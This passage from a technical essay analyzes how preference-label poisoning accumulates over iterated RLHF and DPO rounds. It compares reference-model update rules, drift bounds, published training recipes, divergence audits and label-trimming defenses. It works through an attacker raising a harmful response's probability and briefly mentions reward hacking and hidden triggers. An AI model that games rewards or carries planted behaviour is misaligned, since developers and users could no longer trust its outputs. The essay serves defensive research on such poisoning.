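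*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which updates the reference during a single training run. One version copies the current policy into the reference every fixed number of steps. The other updates the reference after every step to a weighted average of the two models' parameters, with a share $w$ from the current policy and $1-w$ from the old reference. On Pythia models, values of $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 worked best, and the Llama 3 experiments used 0.8. At $w = 0.6$, the original reference's share falls to 1% after five steps, so this average is almost a moving reference.

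A much smaller $w$ would slow the drift but not cap it. In a log-linear policy, averaging weights also averages log odds, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose feedback pushes the log odds of a response by $s$ in every round, and the reference then moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the new policy. After $T$ rounds, the total shift is

$$s\,\big(1 + w(T-1)\big).$$

At $w = 0.1$, drift grows a tenth as fast as with a moving reference, but it is still unbounded. A tenth of the shift from each corrupted round also stays in the reference permanently.

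The interpolated starts that Wolf and colleagues tested follow the same formula. Each iteration begins from a blend of the previous starting point and the policy trained from it, and the KL penalty measures divergence from that blend, so the SFT model's share shrinks every time. These runs did better with a larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that such runs might eventually match those that restart from the SFT model. But their experiments used unpoisoned labels, and a more accurate reward model would not help against labels that consistently favor the wrong response.

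### Merging past policies

Fu and Xue use a merged reference, a weighted average of the policies from all earlier rounds. They freeze those policies and learn the merge weights from preference pairs, with an extra term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy. Without that term, the weights tended to concentrate on a single policy, and the third-round win rate with 10% of preference labels flipped was 63.0% instead of 68.4%. Simple averaging gave 63.7%.

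| Labels flipped | Moving reference, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

Merging gained 8.7 points at 10% flips and 6.9 points with no flips, so most of the improvement may have little to do with resisting noise. At 70% flips, where the labels mostly favor the worse response, merging slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The win rate fell from 49.2% to 48.5% and then to 46.4%.

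A merge can't remove a bias that all the later policies share. The shift in a merged policy's log odds lies between the smallest and largest shifts among its components, so only the original model pulls it toward zero. With equal weights, and with the original model included, a constant push of $s$ per round produces a total shift of

$$s\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T}\right).$$

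This sum is about 2.9 after ten rounds and 5.2 after a hundred. It grows slowly but without limit, because the original model's share keeps falling. If the attacker corrupts only the first round, half of that round's shift remains permanently.

Learned weights could do better or worse. Fu and Xue do not say whether the pairs used to learn them contained flipped labels. If the pairs did, minimizing the loss would put more weight on the past policies that agreed best with those labels, so an attacker who corrupted most of the labels on a topic would also influence the merge.

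### Penalizing divergence from two policies

Drift stays bounded if the original policy keeps a constant share of the reference. One way to achieve this is to penalize divergence from the last policy with weight $\beta$ and from the original policy with weight $\alpha$. Round $t$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{t-1}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

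*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty toward a geometric mixture of the references, which multiplies their probabilities after raising each to a power. For these two references, the optimum is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\; \pi_0(y)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\; e^{r_t(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

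Now compare two responses. Let $g_t$ be the reward gap between them in round $t$, and let $u_t$ be how far their log odds have moved from their value under $\pi_0$. Taking logarithms gives

$$u_t = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,u_{t-1} + \frac{g_t}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_T = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{T-t} g_t.$$

Each round's influence shrinks by the factor $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ every time another round passes. If the attacker can change the gap by at most $2\Delta$ in any round, summing the geometric series limits the total change in log odds to

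$$\frac{2\Delta}{\alpha}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{T}\right] \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

The odds therefore never change by more than a factor of $e^{2\Delta/\alpha}$, however many rounds the attacker corrupts. By the single-round argument, the KL divergence between the clean and corrupted policies is also at most $\Delta^2/(2\alpha^2)$.

In the running example, the harmful response starts at 1% and the attacker widens its reward gap by 1 in every round. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the response's probability rises to 1.6% after one round, 2.1% after two and 2.4% after three, and it approaches but never exceeds 2.7%. With a moving reference and $\beta = 1$, the probability reached 99.6% after ten rounds.

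A fixed reference with $\beta = 1$ also gives a limit of 2.7%. The limits match because the two-penalty policy is exactly what a fixed reference with weight $\alpha$ would produce from a weighted average of all past rewards, with more weight on recent ones. The limit depends only on $\alpha$, while $\beta$ determines how many rounds the average covers.

Compared with using a fixed reference and training on the newest labels alone, averaging over rounds with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ halves the effect of a single corrupted round on log odds and reduces the effect of independent random errors to about 58%. Averaging also lets an honest correction fade gradually when the behavior stops appearing in the samples, instead of vanishing in the next round. Pooling all the labels under a fixed reference also smooths the feedback, but old rounds then lose influence more slowly.

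The derivation assumes that honest feedback produces the same rewards with and without the attack. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, a weaker bound holds without that assumption. The odds stay within a factor of $e^{B/\alpha}$ of their original value, so clean and corrupted runs differ by at most a factor of $e^{2B/\alpha}$. If optimization is imperfect and misses the optimal log odds by at most $\varepsilon$ per round, the errors add up to at most $\varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)/\alpha$, which is $2\varepsilon$ in the example. With a moving reference, they could add up to $T\varepsilon$.

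#### Where the rule comes from

Researchers developed this double penalty to stabilize learning from preferences, not to resist poisoning. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use it in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* to train models on whole conversations. Their method keeps each update close to the last policy and penalizes divergence from a fixed reference. With a learning rate of $\eta = 1/(\alpha+\beta)$, their decay factor, $1 - \alpha\eta$, equals $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. They prove that training converges to the unique equilibrium of the regularized preferences, a policy that no alternative beats once the penalty is included. The earlier Nash-MD algorithm, which they build on, penalizes divergence from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the fixed reference.

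A developer could implement the rule without running two reference models. They would train against the last policy with penalty weight $\beta$, then average the resulting parameters with the original model's, giving the original a share of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This produces exactly the two-penalty policy if the policy is log-linear, but only approximates it for a neural network. There is some evidence that such averaging works well in neural networks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that, for a given amount of alignment, model averaging preserved earlier abilities much better than KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 did.

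The cap disappears if the distant reference also moves on a schedule. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces its reference after a set number of iterations, because the equilibrium under a fixed penalty differs from that of the original preferences. This makes sense when the preferences are not poisoned. In the running example with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, replacing $\pi_0$ every ten rounds would let the harmful response reach 99.5% after a hundred rounds.

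#### How the rules compare

The table applies every rule to the same two cases, with training on only the newest labels. In the attacked case, the harmful response starts at 1% and the attacker adds 1 to its reward gap each round. In the honest case, a harmful response starts at 30% and labelers produce a gap of 1 against it each round. The single-penalty rules use $\beta = 1$.

| Rule | What remains of one corrupted round | Attacked, 10 rounds | Attacked, 100 rounds | Honest, 10 rounds |
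|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | nothing after a clean round | 2.7% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Full replacement each round | all of it | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.002% |
| Replacement every 5 rounds | all or nothing, depending on timing | 6.9% | over 99.9% | 5.5% |
| Averaged reference, $w = 0.1$ | a tenth | 6.3% | 99.8% | 6.0% |
| Equal merge of all policies | half, if it was the first round | 16% | 64% | 2.2% |
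| Two penalties, $\alpha = \beta = 1$ | halves every round | 2.7% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Two penalties, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.8$ | falls by a fifth every round | 47% | 60% | 0.5% |

Every rule applies the same arithmetic to poisoned and honest feedback, so none suppresses the attack without also restricting honest feedback. A cap alone may not be enough. In the last row, drift is bounded with a small $\alpha$, but the bound still allows the harmful response to become the most likely one.

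### What published training recipes do

Most training recipes published in 2025 replace the reference or drop the KL penalty. These recipes are for reasoning models, which learn mainly from automatically checked answers, so the recipes are an imperfect guide to preference training.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 without supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps with a KL weight of 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 used the same weight and interval. At this weight, even a fixed reference would restrict the policy very little. Ignoring the algorithm's reward rescaling, raising one response's reward by 1 relative to another's would multiply its odds against the other by $e^{1000}$ at the optimum.

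DeepSeek used rewards learned from preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's second stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in the reward. This also limited the number of reference replacements during preference training. If DeepSeek kept replacing the reference every 400 steps, counting from the start of the second stage, it would have done so only once in that period.

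DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), keeps the KL term but corrects how training estimates it. Training code often reuses responses from a slightly older policy, which biases the usual estimate. The bias is worst for tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. The correction weights each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one.

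*Scaling Up RL* also keeps the penalty while resetting the reference, and argues that the penalty helps prevent overfitting to spurious reward signals. Others, including the Skywork team, have removed the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples of removing it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that removing it when a learned reward model or a language model judge provides the reward risks reward hacking.

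OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published which reference policy they use for their current models or how often they replace it. Anthropic's 2022 work on iterated RLHF restarted each round from the SFT model, as Wolf and colleagues note, but that is weak evidence of current practice. It is therefore unclear how many widely used models have a cumulative cap on drift from preference training.

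### Does a fixed anchor block improvement?

The main objection to any permanent anchor is that a good model may need to move far from its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that moving the reference raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7%. Their models scored best at larger divergences from the SFT model, and lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference did not match these results. Li and colleagues also moved the reference because a distant one can constrain the policy too much.

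How much an anchor limits learning seems to depend on the setting. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the KL penalty made little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems. In the Skywork team's experiment, however, the penalty nearly halted progress. The first result may not extend to longer runs, where the policy has more time to move away from its starting point.

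Before using any preference data, a developer could improve the model by training it on automatically checked problems without a KL penalty, test the result, and freeze it as $\pi_0$ for all later preference training. An attacker who controls only preference labels can't influence that checkpoint. This doesn't work if preference training comes first or the two kinds of training alternate, and errors in the automatic checks could still corrupt the checkpoint.

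Another option is to move the anchor only after an audit. The total drift then depends on the number of approved updates instead of the number of rounds. In the running example with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, two updates in a hundred rounds would limit the probability of the harmful response to 17%, even if both audits missed the attack. The same two updates would let honest feedback reduce the probability of a harmful response from 30% to about 2%. A good audit would limit the drift further by rejecting a policy whose drift came from poisoned feedback.

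### Checking total divergence

The divergence within each round can stay small while the policy moves far from $\pi_0$, as in the earlier ten-round example, so audits need a measure that covers all the rounds since the last trusted checkpoint. A developer who prefers to move the reference can still keep the original model for these audits.

A developer can estimate the total divergence from samples using the method Lambert describes for the penalty, but replacing the reference with a trusted early checkpoint. Drawing fresh samples from the current model avoids the bias that *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects, because none of the samples come from an older policy.

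The direction of the divergence affects how sensitive it is to new behavior. Suppose the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million at the checkpoint to 10% in the current model. The divergence is 1.06 nats when averaged over the current model's responses but only 0.11 nats when averaged over the checkpoint's, because the checkpoint almost never produces the harmful response.

A single alarm threshold is hard to set, because successful training on unpoisoned data also moves the model a long way. Tracking the log odds between selected harmful and harmless responses, topic by topic, may be more useful. Under the two-penalty rule, those log odds can't move by more than the largest reward gap divided by $\alpha$. If a developer expects gaps of at most 2 on a topic and uses $\alpha = 1$, a shift of 3 means the gaps were larger than expected or training departed from the optimum.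 Either would justify examining the labels. Tracking can't reveal a hidden trigger that the test prompts omit, and it depends on the early checkpoint being trustworthy.

### Trimming influential comparisons

Developers can also reduce the reward shift itself by limiting the influence of individual labels. Yang and colleagues do this for DPO with log-linear policies in their October 2026 paper. A flip shifts the gradient of such a policy by a fixed amount whose size doesn't depend on which label is correct, so a developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false.

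Their first method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect. A second, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them with reduced weight. Suppose the attacker flips at most $K$ of $N$ labels, and let $\delta$ be the largest possible flip effect among the comparisons that Trim-K keeps. The surviving flips can then change the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Discarding clean data adds a separate error, which they also bound. If $\Delta_G$ is the total gradient error and $\mu_G$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, the weights end up within $\Delta_G/\mu_G$ of those from clean training. This holds for any length of training and any choice of at most $K$ flips, as long as both runs stay within a fixed radius of the reference. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta_G/\mu_G)^2$.

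This guarantee can be very loose. With $\beta = 1$, 1% of labels flipped, and the 384 features from Yang and colleagues' main experiment, their explicit formula gives a limit of about 267 nats. That figure already assumes favorable conditions, in which the feature differences have the maximum length and spread evenly in all directions, and the curvature is as high as possible. Adding the ridge term described earlier increases the curvature and can tighten the limit, but it also moves the policy away from the clean DPO solution.

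The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, trimming reduced the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018 nats, and soft trimming to 0.064. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, trimming with the ridge term gave 0.118, only slightly better than the 0.130 from the ridge term alone.

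The weaker result makes sense because trimming depends on the size of a flip's effect, not its direction. If an attacker flips many ordinary comparisons on one topic, trimming may remove few of them. The method also needs an upper limit on the number of flips. The guarantee holds only if this limit is at least the true number, but setting it too high discards useful data. In tests with smaller attacks, the error introduced by the defense sometimes outweighed the damage it prevented.

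Training with trimming still needs a stable anchor. Suppose trimming limits the difference between clean and corrupted weights to $D$ in each round, with the same comparisons available to both runs. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, a persistent attacker can build up a difference of up to $TD$ over $T$ rounds. If the developer instead averages the new weights equally with the original model's after each round, the total difference never exceeds $D$.
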